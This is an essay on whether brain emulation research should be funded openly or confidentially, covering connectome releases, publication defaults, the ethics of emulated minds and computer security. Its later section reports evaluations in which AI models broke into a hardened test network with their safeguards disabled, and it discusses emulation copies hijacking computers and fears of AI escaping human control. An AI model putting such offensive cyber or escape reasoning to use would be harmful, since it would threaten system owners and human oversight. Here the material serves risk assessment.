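# Open or confidential funding for brain emulation: who should lead, and on what terms

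## What brain emulation projects do, and what "open" and "confidential" mean

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. The model would represent the brain's neurons and connections at a chosen level of detail, and it would respond as the brain does because the same causes operate inside it. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Scientists who want emulations mostly hope to learn how neural circuits produce memory and decisions, or to test treatments on a model before giving them to patients. Some also expect emulation to lead to AI systems that share the brain's architecture.

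The standard technical treatment of brain emulation came out of a two-day workshop in May 2007. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, brought together specialists in brain scanning, computing and neurobiology. The event page, Oxford Martin School's *Workshop*, described the goal as "one-to-one modelling of the function of the human brain". Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the resulting roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field again in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and kept the roadmap's definitions.

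Whoever funds a brain emulation project has a say in which results outsiders see and what kind of organisation runs it. Both choices depend on what the project produces along the way.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

Researchers begin by recording a living animal's neurons while it perceives and moves, using either electrodes or fluorescent indicators viewed through a microscope. Electrodes time each electrical spike to the millisecond but reach only hundreds to a few thousand cells. Calcium imaging, the main optical method, covers up to about a million cells in the mouse cortex but is too slow to catch individual spikes in many types of neuron. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, to find out what those neurons cause. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no group had yet simultaneously recorded more than 90 per cent of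 any animal's neurons at single-neuron resolution.

Mapping the structure destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people check and correct the traced paths, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which others. Electron microscope images show little about molecules, so they miss much of what determines how strongly one cell acts on another. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve the connections, and it preserves molecular labels.

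In the last stage, modellers write equations for each neuron and connect the neurons according to the connectome. The equations may describe a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or track individual ion channels. The modellers tune the model until it reproduces the recorded activity, then test it against recordings they did not use for tuning. They may also attach the model to a simulated body and compare its movements with the animal's.

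Different groups often do these jobs, so the later group depends on what the earlier one released. In 2024, for example, researchers at Berkeley published a model of the fruit fly's brain using a wiring diagram that other scientists had spent five years digitising. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the company Eon Systems has since joined a connectome-based model to a simulated fly body. Neither project could have started where it did if the mapping team had kept its data confidential.

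### Emulation and simulation

People often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but the difference matters to a funder who wants only one of them. A simulation matches a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that cause them, while an emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those processes at a chosen level of detail.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from the structure that stores it, or report that there was none. The language model can't do this because the diary contains far too little information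 to determine the state of the writer's brain.

Telling the two apart in practice is harder. The same paper proposes a "minimal brain emulation", a baseline that scores a model on criteria such as the accuracy of its wiring, its range of cell types and its capacity to change with experience. It reserves the word "whole" for models with at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons. A model that passes the baseline is only a candidate, and how faithfully it predicts the real brain is measured separately. The baseline is also only one group's proposal. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, said in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the field has no consensus on what "good enough" means. Without an agreed test, outsiders who cannot examine a model and its data have little basis for judging a claim of emulation.

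### How far the work has got

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Models now reproduce some of its crawling and sensing, but nobody has emulated it. Davy Deng, another MIT student in the McGovern article, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to run a brain. A 2023 experiment supports him. Randi and colleagues measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head and found that the flow often differs from what they would expect from the anatomy, because cells also signal outside their synapses. In larval zebrafish, researchers can record from about 80 per cent of the brain. They have also imaged whole brains, but had not finished proofreading them when the 2025 survey appeared. Structural mapping is furthest along in the fruit fly. A map of the female brain, with about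 140,000 neurons, came out in 2024, and in September 2026 a consortium published a map of the male's brain and nerve cord together. The male map has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

Mammals are much further off. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the largest dense map in the 2025 survey covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with roughly 120,000 of them. For humans the largest piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but without measured wiring. Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey, explains in Asimov Press'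 *Building Brains on a Computer* that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections. At 1/120th of natural speed, the run took around ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain time.

Forecasts vary with who makes them. A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, gives three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fly, and a few decades for a human. For a complete mouse connectome, the McGovern article cites an estimate of 10 to 15 years, while Schons thinks about five would be possible with the newest methods. The more hopeful figures count as roughly one opinion, because the Allen Institute was reporting on a survey that Schons led and one of the institute's investigators co-wrote.

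Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and that the total is probably under 5,000 even counting people in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. They acknowledge that the number is hard to determine. If the lower figure is about right, a confidential project that hired 50 of those specialists would take at least a tenth of the field out of open discussion, and their colleagues would probably notice.

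### What a project can open or close

Open science means publishing data, methods, code and findings so that outsiders can check and reuse them. Confidential funding is money given on terms that keep the project, its methods, its results or the funder's identity secret. A project can be open in some of these respects and closed in others.

Raw data are the recordings, the brain images and the maps traced from them. The male fly consortium and the team behind the human fragment both made their entire datasets public. Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created* reports that more than 200 papers cited the human reconstruction after its first release. Citations don't prove that anyone reused the data, but Jeff Lichtman, one of the scientists behind the map, said the dataset was too large for any one laboratory to explore. Storing such large datasets and serving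 them to users is also expensive. A whole mouse brain imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

Tools are the microscopes, stains and tracing software. If a laboratory publishes a connectome but keeps the software that made it private, others can study that brain but can't readily map the next one. Code here means the model itself. OpenWorm, a community project that has been modelling the worm since 2011, lets anyone explore its simulations through a web platform. Findings are the conclusions, normally published in a paper, which can describe a model without including the code needed to run it.

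A funder can also publish or withhold the budget, and can give its name or stay anonymous. The 2025 survey names its funder, the Fieldcrest Foundation, on the cover. A funder can even keep the whole project secret, so the public record can't show how many such projects there are, or whether there are any.

Openness is often a matter of degree. Under controlled access, approved users may work with data or a model on stated conditions, but the data or model is not released to the public. An embargo is an agreed delay between producing a result and publishing it.

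### Why funders and researchers close things

People keep parts of a project confidential for quite different reasons, and each reason covers only some of the items above.

| Reason | What it gives grounds for withholding | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Tools, code and sometimes data that a company hopes to sell or build on | When the secret loses its commercial value |
| State security | Whatever a government classifies, possibly including the project's existence | When the government lifts the restriction |
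| The donor's privacy | The donor's name and the size of the gift | When the donor chooses |
| Fear of misuse | Particular results that would help someone do harm | When safeguards exist, or when others publish the same thing |
| Scientific priority | Data and findings before their first publication | When the paper comes out |

Who can end the secrecy also differs. Scientists who keep results secret so they can publish first can release them whenever they like, and they often do so by posting a preprint, a version of the paper that appears before the journal's. The male fly team did this, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Neither scientists nor a private funder can lift classification, a state's legal restriction of information on grounds of national security.

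A reason for keeping one item confidential is sometimes wrongly used to withhold others. A donor's wish for anonymity, for example, doesn't justify withholding a connectome. Fear of misuse is the easiest reason to overextend, because the outsiders who might dispute it can't see the withheld result. If a company cites safety when it withholds a tracing tool that it also plans to sell, the funder should at least ask whether safety or commercial interest alone would be enough for the company to withhold it.

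The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced on 2 November 2026, combines openness with confidentiality. It plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and to train an AI model on the data. On its project page, *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute promises to make the datasets and models freely available to researchers worldwide, with "public or controlled access" for the data, and to make the code open source. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are publicly named as donors, with further money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. But Stanford would not disclose how much they are giving, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

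So the project is open about its donors, open by promise about its data and code, and closed about its budget. The missing figure doesn't stop anyone from checking the science. It does stop other funders from working out what an hour of such data costs, or whether the plan is affordable elsewhere. (The "digital twin" would be a simulation in the sense used here, since it learns to predict brain activity from scans that don't resolve single neurons.)

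### The funder's decisions in order

Before choosing who should lead, the funder has to decide item by item what to publish, with a reason for anything withheld. Those decisions narrow the choice of leader. A funder who wants every brain map to be public will judge a company that plans to sell access to its maps, or a military agency that can classify them, differently from a university or a non-profit institute.

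The second decision is who should lead, and it depends on more than openness. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the next steps need large, coordinated engineering teams, and that specialised startups or focused research organisations may suit this work better than academic laboratories alone. A focused research organisation is a time-limited non-profit with a full-time team that builds one tool or dataset. Their argument is about engineering capacity, and their survey deliberately leaves out ethical and social questions. One of the five authors, Philip Shiu, is a senior scientist at Eon Systems, so readers may want to discount the advice on startups a little.

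The terms come last because they have to fit both the results and the organisation. They specify when each dataset or piece of code must be released, who may approve a delay and on what grounds, and how the funder will check that the grantee has complied.

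## Deciding which results to publish

A brain emulation project produces results over many years, and the funder can decide separately whether to publish each one. It makes sense to ask who would gain from publication, who could misuse the result, and whether anyone could undo the release.

A project usually can't undo a release, because it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded, but it can still publish a withheld file later. This is a reason to wait when release might do serious harm. The reason is much weaker when nobody can say what the harm would be, because other groups must repeat the work or do without it in the meantime.

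### Imaging tools

Published tools help any laboratory that wants to map a brain. Better tracing software, for example, would spare the next team much of the human labour that went into the male fly map. Shared tools also let outsiders contribute. FlyWire, the Princeton project that mapped the female fly's brain, has received more than 100,000 cell labels from its community.

Tracing software harms nobody by itself, but people who object to publishing it worry that methods that work on a fly may, with improvement, work on larger brains. Live Science reported that Carlos Ribeiro, whose group at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon contributed to the male fly map, called the work a technical roadmap for mapping mice and humans. A laboratory can't take back a published method. But others need microscopes and trained staff to use it, so it spreads more slowly than a file, which leaves some time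 to react.

### Animal connectomes and the fly release

A connectome is useful to many more people than the team that made it. Researchers compared maps of a male and a female fly's nervous systems and found 262 cell types that only one sex has, and 114 that are in both but connected differently, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). Ribeiro's group traced the taste receptors on the fly's legs, wings and mouthparts to the circuits that control swallowing and walking. A scientist who wants to know how taste affects walking can now look up which neurons link the taste receptors to the walking circuits and decide which to switch off.

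A serious misuse of a fly's wiring diagram is hard to imagine, and the 2026 release gives some idea of what outsiders do with one. The Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) led the mapping, and Google Research supplied much of the software that traced the neurons. Infobae dates version 1.0 of the data to 8 June 2026. The paper in *Cell* and Google's announcement followed on 3 September. The data carry an open licence, according to *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, an article on the Russian gaming site Playground.ru.

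Within a week of the announcement, programmers had connected simulations of the fly's nervous system to video games. If Infobae's date is right, they could have started three months earlier. Google's publicity seems to have mattered more than the release itself.

The software engineer Alex Wormuth began with Doom, a shooting game from 1993. His program turns each frame of the game into signals for 3,335 cells that detect brightness and 811 that detect colour, and converts the network's activity into turns, steps and shots. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the part of the brain where flies form memories. The character was still dying after thousands of rounds. Wormuth warned that he had no proof that the model was learning to survive longer, and an earlier version had failed his tests for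 a conditioned reflex, Playground.ru reported.

Another developer, Jessica Paquette, had the model control Super Mario 64, where Mario kept jumping into a wall. She said OpenAI's GPT Astra wrote all of the code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. So people no longer need much programming skill to do something with a published brain map, and a funder can't count on technical difficulty to limit who uses one.

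Wormuth also built Stonkfly, which shows the simulated fly a price chart and lets it buy, sell or hold cryptocurrency. A profit stimulates 15 reward cells and a loss stimulates two aversive ones. Anyone can download Stonkfly and run it on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Engineer turns simulated fly brain into a crypto day trader*. Protos' *A ‘fly’ is now trading crypto and is only down 1%* reported that it had lost almost a dollar out of about a hundred after a day's trading. Hackaday's *Fly Brain Connectome Used To Trade Stocks And Play Games* (2026) noted that Wormuth hasn't checked whether it has any skill, and he warned that a rising market can make any buyer look skilled.

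Evan Smith, a graduate student, made the Minecraft version, in which the simulated neurons steer a virtual fly around the game. Smith described it as "an interactive way to explore a connectome, not evidence of consciousness".

Commentators disagree about how much these demonstrations have to do with the fly's brain. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, argued that they confirm the map's practical value because they show that a mapped brain can take in arbitrary information and produce decisions. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most of them don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. In a full loop, what the fly sees would travel through its own wiring to its muscles, and the movement would change what it sees next. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration, a game in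 which players slash at blocks in time to music, said that the model had overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. The model was hardly using visual input. Other developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until the output looked right. Mineault wrote that the connectome is irrelevant in those cases.

He traced the difficulty to what a connectome leaves out. The map reduces to a large table of numbers Aᵢⱼ, each of which counts the synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if the connection is inhibitory. The simplest simulations, such as the 2024 Berkeley model of the fly, give every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection to *g* × Aᵢⱼ, where *g* is a single constant that researchers find by trial and error. The table doesn't record how much current a synapse passes, how long the signal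 takes, or how individual neurons differ. Simulations this crude can produce a few simple behaviours, but to get a simulated fly to play a game, the developer has to add something, and the addition may account for the whole score. One way to check would be to shuffle the connections at random and see whether the score drops.

The release did little harm. Traders launched fly-themed joke currencies, and some users worried that people were torturing a virtual insect. Mineault answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the simulations aren't conscious. The scientific value has so far come from the papers that used the map, though he thinks the public experiments may yet produce some real science. This experience with one insect is much weaker evidence of what people would do with a map of a mouse.

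### Recordings of activity

Recordings help modellers most, because they contain the information about signal strength and timing that wiring diagrams leave out. Publishing them can also save another group from repeating the experiment on more animals. Animal recordings raise no privacy concerns, and recordings alone would be of little use to anyone with bad intentions.

Recordings of neural activity become more revealing when combined with a map of the same tissue. The MICrONS project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, then mapped the connections and made the results public. If a laboratory recorded the same cells before, during and after an animal learned something, and then mapped them, the data would show a good deal about how connections change with experience. A funder worried about that knowledge spreading should review such a dataset more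 carefully than a recording alone, because once it is published, others can work out the rules for those changes themselves.

### Rules for how neurons compute and learn

These rules are equations for how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes and for how its connections strengthen or weaken with use. Modellers need them for any emulation meant to remember things, and doctors might use them to understand disorders of memory. AI developers could also use them, possibly to build systems that learn more efficiently. Ribeiro said the fly's nervous system could suggest principles for this, since it does sophisticated computation with few neurons and little energy. Because a learning rule may fit on one page, it is the hardest result to withdraw once published.

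Some people who fear that advanced AI will escape human control argue against all research on brain emulation, because AI developers could use its partial results. An emulation needs many components, including accurate models of each type of neuron and of the slow chemical changes behind learning. Some components are much easier to get than others, so researchers will have a few of them years before they have them all. An AI developer can use those few and train substitutes for the rest by machine learning. The substitutes needn't resemble the brain's versions as long as the system performs well. Someone who wants a faithful copy of a person can't use substitutes to the same extent, because each one makes the copy less like the person.

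These critics think a complete human emulation would be very valuable because it would be a fast-thinking mind with human values. But they also think that a project that gets only halfway will mostly have helped AI developers, and that projects are far more likely to get halfway than to finish.

They admit that little has passed from neuroscience to AI so far. They say this is because neuroscientists don't yet understand enough of the brain for it to be worth copying. That may be true, but then the record so far can't support their forecast. The fly demonstrations don't help either side much, since they are hobby projects in which the brain map often did very little. AI developers may also build very capable systems without any help from brain research, in which case the spillover would hardly matter.

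The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, shares the worry about learning rules but argues that connectomics is different. He thinks the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits, each with a particular job. A map of an adult's cortex mostly records what the learning algorithm has produced, much as the numbers inside a trained AI model are the result of training, not a description of how it was done. Neuroscientists have already published an enormous number of papers on the cortex, and Byrnes expects more maps to add only slightly to what they know about how it learns.

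Byrnes expects maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem to help a great deal, because few laboratories have the patience to work out so many circuits one at a time. He believes some of these circuits produce human social instincts. If AI developers build systems that learn as the cortex does, they will need to know how to give those systems something like compassion, and he would like that knowledge to come before the systems do. Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, and point out that existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex omit the deep structures most relevant to reward and social behaviour. The two pieces aren't independent, though, since Marblestone commented on a draft of Byrnes's post.

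The obvious objection is that someone could build a model from a published mouse connectome, which includes the cortex, then enlarge the cortex and train the model into something more capable than a mouse. Byrnes's argument implies that the map would contribute little, because the training is the hard part. Nobody has tried this. Byrnes also says that a connectome alone is not enough to explain the social circuits, and that other researchers would have to interpret it and run follow-up experiments.

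Both positions are mainly about which research should happen, and they don't translate directly into advice about publication. The critics doubt that any project could keep its methods secret for the many years an emulation would take, because staff change jobs and the mere news that something works encourages others to try it. If they are right, a funder who supports the work confidentially pays for the dangerous research and only delays the leak, so it would be better to fund something else. Their argument supports secrecy only if the work is already under way. In that case, the project should at least hold back new learning rules and detailed neuron models, and perhaps the tools that make such models easy to build.

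If Byrnes is right instead, his reasons for funding connectomics are also reasons to publish the maps. Most of the people who would use a map of the hypothalamus to make AI safer work outside the project that produced it, and they couldn't use a confidential map. But his reasons don't support publishing new learning rules, because he wants people to understand the cortex's algorithm as late as possible.

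The two sides disagree sharply about what to fund, but both give a funder reasons to be careful with learning rules. They still disagree about mammal connectomes. I think Byrnes has the stronger argument about publishing them, because so much data on the mouse cortex is already public that withholding one more map would protect very little.

The same consideration applies to learning rules. Journals regularly publish work on how synapses change, so withholding another ordinary paper would achieve nothing. Delaying publication makes sense when a rule is new and might let an artificial system learn something it couldn't learn with existing methods. An independent reviewer could assess this before publication. A delay wouldn't prevent misuse of a powerful rule, but it would give the funder time to decide carefully whether to publish it.

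### Running animal models

A model that runs is more useful than a map, because people can do experiments on it. If the model were accurate enough, laboratories could test a drug or a lesion on it first, and some have suggested that virtual lab animals could replace real ones. A published model also lets outsiders check whether it behaves as its makers claim. Publishing a model poses a greater risk to AI safety than publishing a map, because the model includes whatever rules its makers have worked out.

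People may also be able to wrong the model itself. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) surveyed the field's ethics to work out what responsible policy would look like. He concluded that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposed a principle of analogy, which says that people should judge the treatment of a virtual animal by comparing it with the treatment of a real one. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recalled switching off his computer one evening and wondering whether he had killed the neural network running on it. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was stepping on, but that a sufficiently complex one might deserve some care.

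The principle is useful because a funder can apply it without settling whether software can suffer, though the funder does need some idea of how closely the model resembles the animal. Stonkfly stimulates aversive neurons whenever it loses money, and Wormuth says it has no mechanism for pain. Mineault's list of what such simulations leave out is a good reason to believe him. A better model would resemble a fly more closely, but people swat real flies without much hesitation, and animal research rules mostly ignore insects.

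Moral concerns about a validated mouse emulation would be harder to dismiss. Researchers usually have to convince an ethics committee that an experiment justifies hurting a real mouse, and by analogy they should have to do the same for an emulated one. If anyone can download the model freely, no committee will know about the experiment. Controlled access would let a committee review requests before anyone runs the model, while preserving most of the scientific benefit. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* reports Sandberg's prediction that the first attempts will use simple animals such as pond snails and fruit flies, with vertebrates later. Funders would therefore have some years to test access rules on animal emulations before any human emulation existed.

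### Human brain scans

The term "human brain scan" covers both scans detailed enough to become an emulation and coarser imaging, such as Stanford plans to collect. The coarser imaging is still personal data, and volunteers could suffer if an employer or insurer learned of a disorder from it. Researchers elsewhere gain a lot from such data, and controlled access gives them most of that benefit.

If the brain stores memories mainly in its connections, as Byrnes thinks, then a scan detailed enough to emulate someone would contain everything they remembered, whether or not anyone could read it yet. Removing the donor's name wouldn't make it anonymous. The scan would also contain the secrets of relatives, friends and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Since mapping destroys the brain, the donor would already be dead and couldn't change their mind about who may use the scan. These problems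 are some way off, because the cubic millimetre of human brain that scientists have already published is far too small to raise them, and nobody knows how to read a memory from a connectome.

Anyone who had the scan and could run it could set a copy to do the donor's job, then start a hundred more for the cost of the computers. The copies would need no training, because the donor had already spent years acquiring the skill. Companies therefore have a strong motive to obtain such scans, and publishing one would give everybody the donor's labour for free.

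The copies may also have interests of their own. Inverse quotes a paper by Cerullo, which argues that personal identity can branch into several copies, each continuous in consciousness with the original. If he is right, every copy could claim to be the person who signed the consent form, and none would have agreed to what strangers do to the others. If he is wrong, the copies might be new people who never signed anything. Either way, permission to keep a scan for research isn't permission to run it. A funder should ask donors for each permission separately, and should not publish a scan that might become runnable later.

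### A running human emulation

Publishing a working human emulation would let scientists everywhere test it and stop the original team from monopolising the work. It would also give anyone with a large enough computer control of a mind that may be able to suffer. They could pause, alter, copy or delete the emulation. They could also make it work without rest and, if it complained, restore an earlier version that remembered none of this. In a paper that builds on Sandberg's work, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski examines how vulnerable such minds would be and looks for institutional ways to protect them.

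Secrecy could also hide mistreatment. If a company or agency runs an emulation in private, outsiders may never learn that it exists, and mistreatment would leave no injured body to find. An emulated person might ask for help if someone gave them a way to contact the outside world, but an emulated animal couldn't. Chomanski treats humanlike and animal-like emulations separately.

Publishing the emulation file would replace one hidden operator with thousands, because each person who downloaded it would also run it in private. Everyone would know that the emulation existed, but not how these users treated their copies, and nobody could undo the release.

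To notice mistreatment, outsiders need information about how the operator behaves. The project can publish how many copies it runs, for what purposes and under what conditions, while keeping the emulation file confidential. It can also let independent inspectors examine its records and talk to the emulation without the operator present. This arrangement fails if the inspectors are weak or someone steals the file. It's still better than publishing everything or nothing, and a funder who can't get the operator to accept inspection shouldn't pay to run a human emulation.

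### A default for each output

The defaults below are starting points. Researchers have already published imaging tools, fly maps, animal recordings and simple fly models, so experience supports the advice on those. Nobody has yet built a faithful mammal emulation or made a human brain scan that could be run as an emulation, so the advice on those depends on argument alone.

| Output | Default | Main reason | When to choose differently |
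|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging tools | Publish | They save other laboratories years of work | Delay if a tool would suddenly make detailed scans of whole human brains cheap |
| Animal connectomes | Publish | Most of the benefit goes to outsiders, and the fly release did little harm | Review mammal maps first if they come with recordings of learning |
| Recordings of animal activity | Publish | Modellers can't fit their models without them | Delay if they track learning in tissue that someone has also mapped |
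| Rules for how neurons compute and learn | Delay for independent review | They are the likeliest result to help AI developers, and nobody can recall them | Publish at once if the rule adds little to what is already public |
| Running animal models | Publish for worms and insects, controlled access for mammals | Outsiders can check the model, while a committee reviews painful experiments | Tighten access if a simple animal's model turns out to be unexpectedly faithful |
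| Human brain scans | Controlled access | They are personal data that researchers can still share safely | Withhold any scan detailed enough that someone might one day run it |
| A running human emulation | Withhold the file, publish how many copies run and how the operator treats them | Anyone could copy and mistreat a published mind | Allow inspectors and approved researchers to work with it on the operator's premises |

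## Deciding whether openness makes emulation safer

Judging each result separately misses their combined effect. If funders publish most results, many groups may become able to emulate a human at about the same time. If funders keep them confidential, one group is more likely to do so first, with software nobody else has. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the case for openness as a safety policy depends on computer security.

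### The argument from computer security

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if computer owners can stop others from using their processor time without permission. If processor time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to be more destabilising for world politics. Open technology also appears safer to them if operators can secure the computers that run emulations, but they think it may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Because there are some arguments that computers can be made secure enough, they tentatively favour open scientific methods and free software, which is code that anyone may use, inspect and change.

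Processor time may matter so much in this argument because anyone who has an emulation can run as many copies as their computers allow. The copies could do research, plan a war or break into other computers. Once everyone has the software, how much a group can get done depends largely on how much processor time it controls.

If owners do control their machines, a group that wants to run a thousand emulations must buy or rent the computers. That takes money and time, and rivals will probably notice such a large order. Publishing the software keeps one group from gaining the sudden advantage it could have if it alone had a working program, and it lets outsiders look for faults in the code.

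Now suppose computers are easy to hijack. Publishing the emulation software would let anyone, even a group with little money, try to run emulations on other people's computers. Copies of a skilled hacker could then take over more computers to run more copies. A government that feared this might attack a rival's computers before the rival could act.

This reasoning has a gap, because secrecy also depends on computer security. If a confidential project's computers are hopelessly insecure, thieves can copy its software. The most capable attackers, probably states, would get it first, while people who might have prepared defences would never have seen it. Bad security makes openness more dangerous, but it undermines secrecy too, so it is a better argument for delaying a runnable emulation, or for running it only on machines with no outside connection, than for funding the whole field confidentially.

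The danger also depends on how much computing an emulation needs. A forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that each one would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. A thief would have to take over a large data centre to run a single copy, and the centre's owner would notice. If the estimate is roughly right, stolen processor time won't matter much until emulations run on far cheaper hardware. But nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

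### Computer security in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can break into computers. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported growth in the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then beat both trends. They succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure their limits. AISI also had models attack whole simulated company networks, but these were small and undefended.

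In December the institute published results from a better protected network with no intentional vulnerabilities, which it had spent five months building and securing. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while an older model always failed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the newer of the two needed a median of about 15 hours and $168 of computing. The institute called the results a lower bound and saw no evidence that progress would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

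The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in the centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But he warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that he also said the test network may have been more secure than many real ones.

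A few companies also cannot keep such abilities to themselves for long. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on these tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

AI also strengthens defence, and so far it may have helped defenders more than attackers, as the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* argues. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers a specialised model, found more than 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. Google's analysts reported that attackers had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of the flaws found.

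Defenders repair flaws much more slowly than they find them. Last year companies fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and many organisations take 30 to 60 days to fix a critical one, which can be far too slow. In October 2026 the details of a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, leaked more than 12 hours before the fix was due, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*. Governments had advised affected organisations to take their systems offline until the fix was available.

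The PHP flaw also shows a limit of free software. Anyone could read the code, and signs of the problem had been visible since 2024, but nobody grasped how serious it was until researchers used AI. Publishing emulation software would likewise let outsiders check it, but wouldn't ensure that anyone did. AI lets both defenders and attackers check code easily, so a project that publishes its code needs people who can issue a fix within hours, which a research group can't provide if its only programmer leaves at the end of a grant.

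All this makes Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative optimism harder to defend for ordinary computers. Insecurity may still be avoidable, since the December test had no human defenders and an operator could disconnect an emulation from the internet. A few isolated machines are much easier to protect than all the world's computers. But once someone publishes an emulation, it can run on anybody's machines, including badly protected ones.

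The 2026 evidence supports withholding a runnable human emulation, at least until computers are more secure. It has little bearing on fly brain maps or neuron-tracing software, because someone who took control of a data centre couldn't use either to run a human emulation. Funders also can't infer much from it about the 2040s, when attackers and defenders will both have very different tools.

### Whether an earlier arrival is safer

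Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the first emulation needs a whole data centre, only a few will run at first, and more will follow as computers get cheaper. If researchers learn to emulate a brain only after computers have become vastly cheaper, the first success could lead to millions of emulations almost at once.

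Sandberg had built a model that helps to show when each of these might happen. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 scenarios by drawing the uncertain quantities at random. Each scenario has a computing requirement *C*, which depends on how much detail an emulation turns out to need. It also has a computing budget *B* between a million and a billion dollars, with low budgets as likely as high ones on a logarithmic scale. Computing power per dollar, *M(t)*, follows past trends but eventually levels off. The hardware is ready at the first date *t* when

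*M(t)* × *B* ≥ *C*.

Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning whole brains would begin within 30 years of 2014 and typically take about a decade. Turning scans into working models is harder to predict, so he gave it a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. In his model, emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

The model's 2014 forecast was a 50 per cent chance of emulation by 2064, provided that it ever arrives. The middle half of the scenarios fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 per cent came before 2040. Sandberg advised taking these predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the inputs were largely his own guesses. Computers never became powerful enough in a fifth of scenarios, or in about half when the model used older data on computer prices. According to the forum post on the AI transition, current expert forecasts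 are for the mid-2040s at the earliest, and are generally for simulating a brain for a few seconds.

The more useful result for a funder is how the arrival changes with whichever ingredient comes last.

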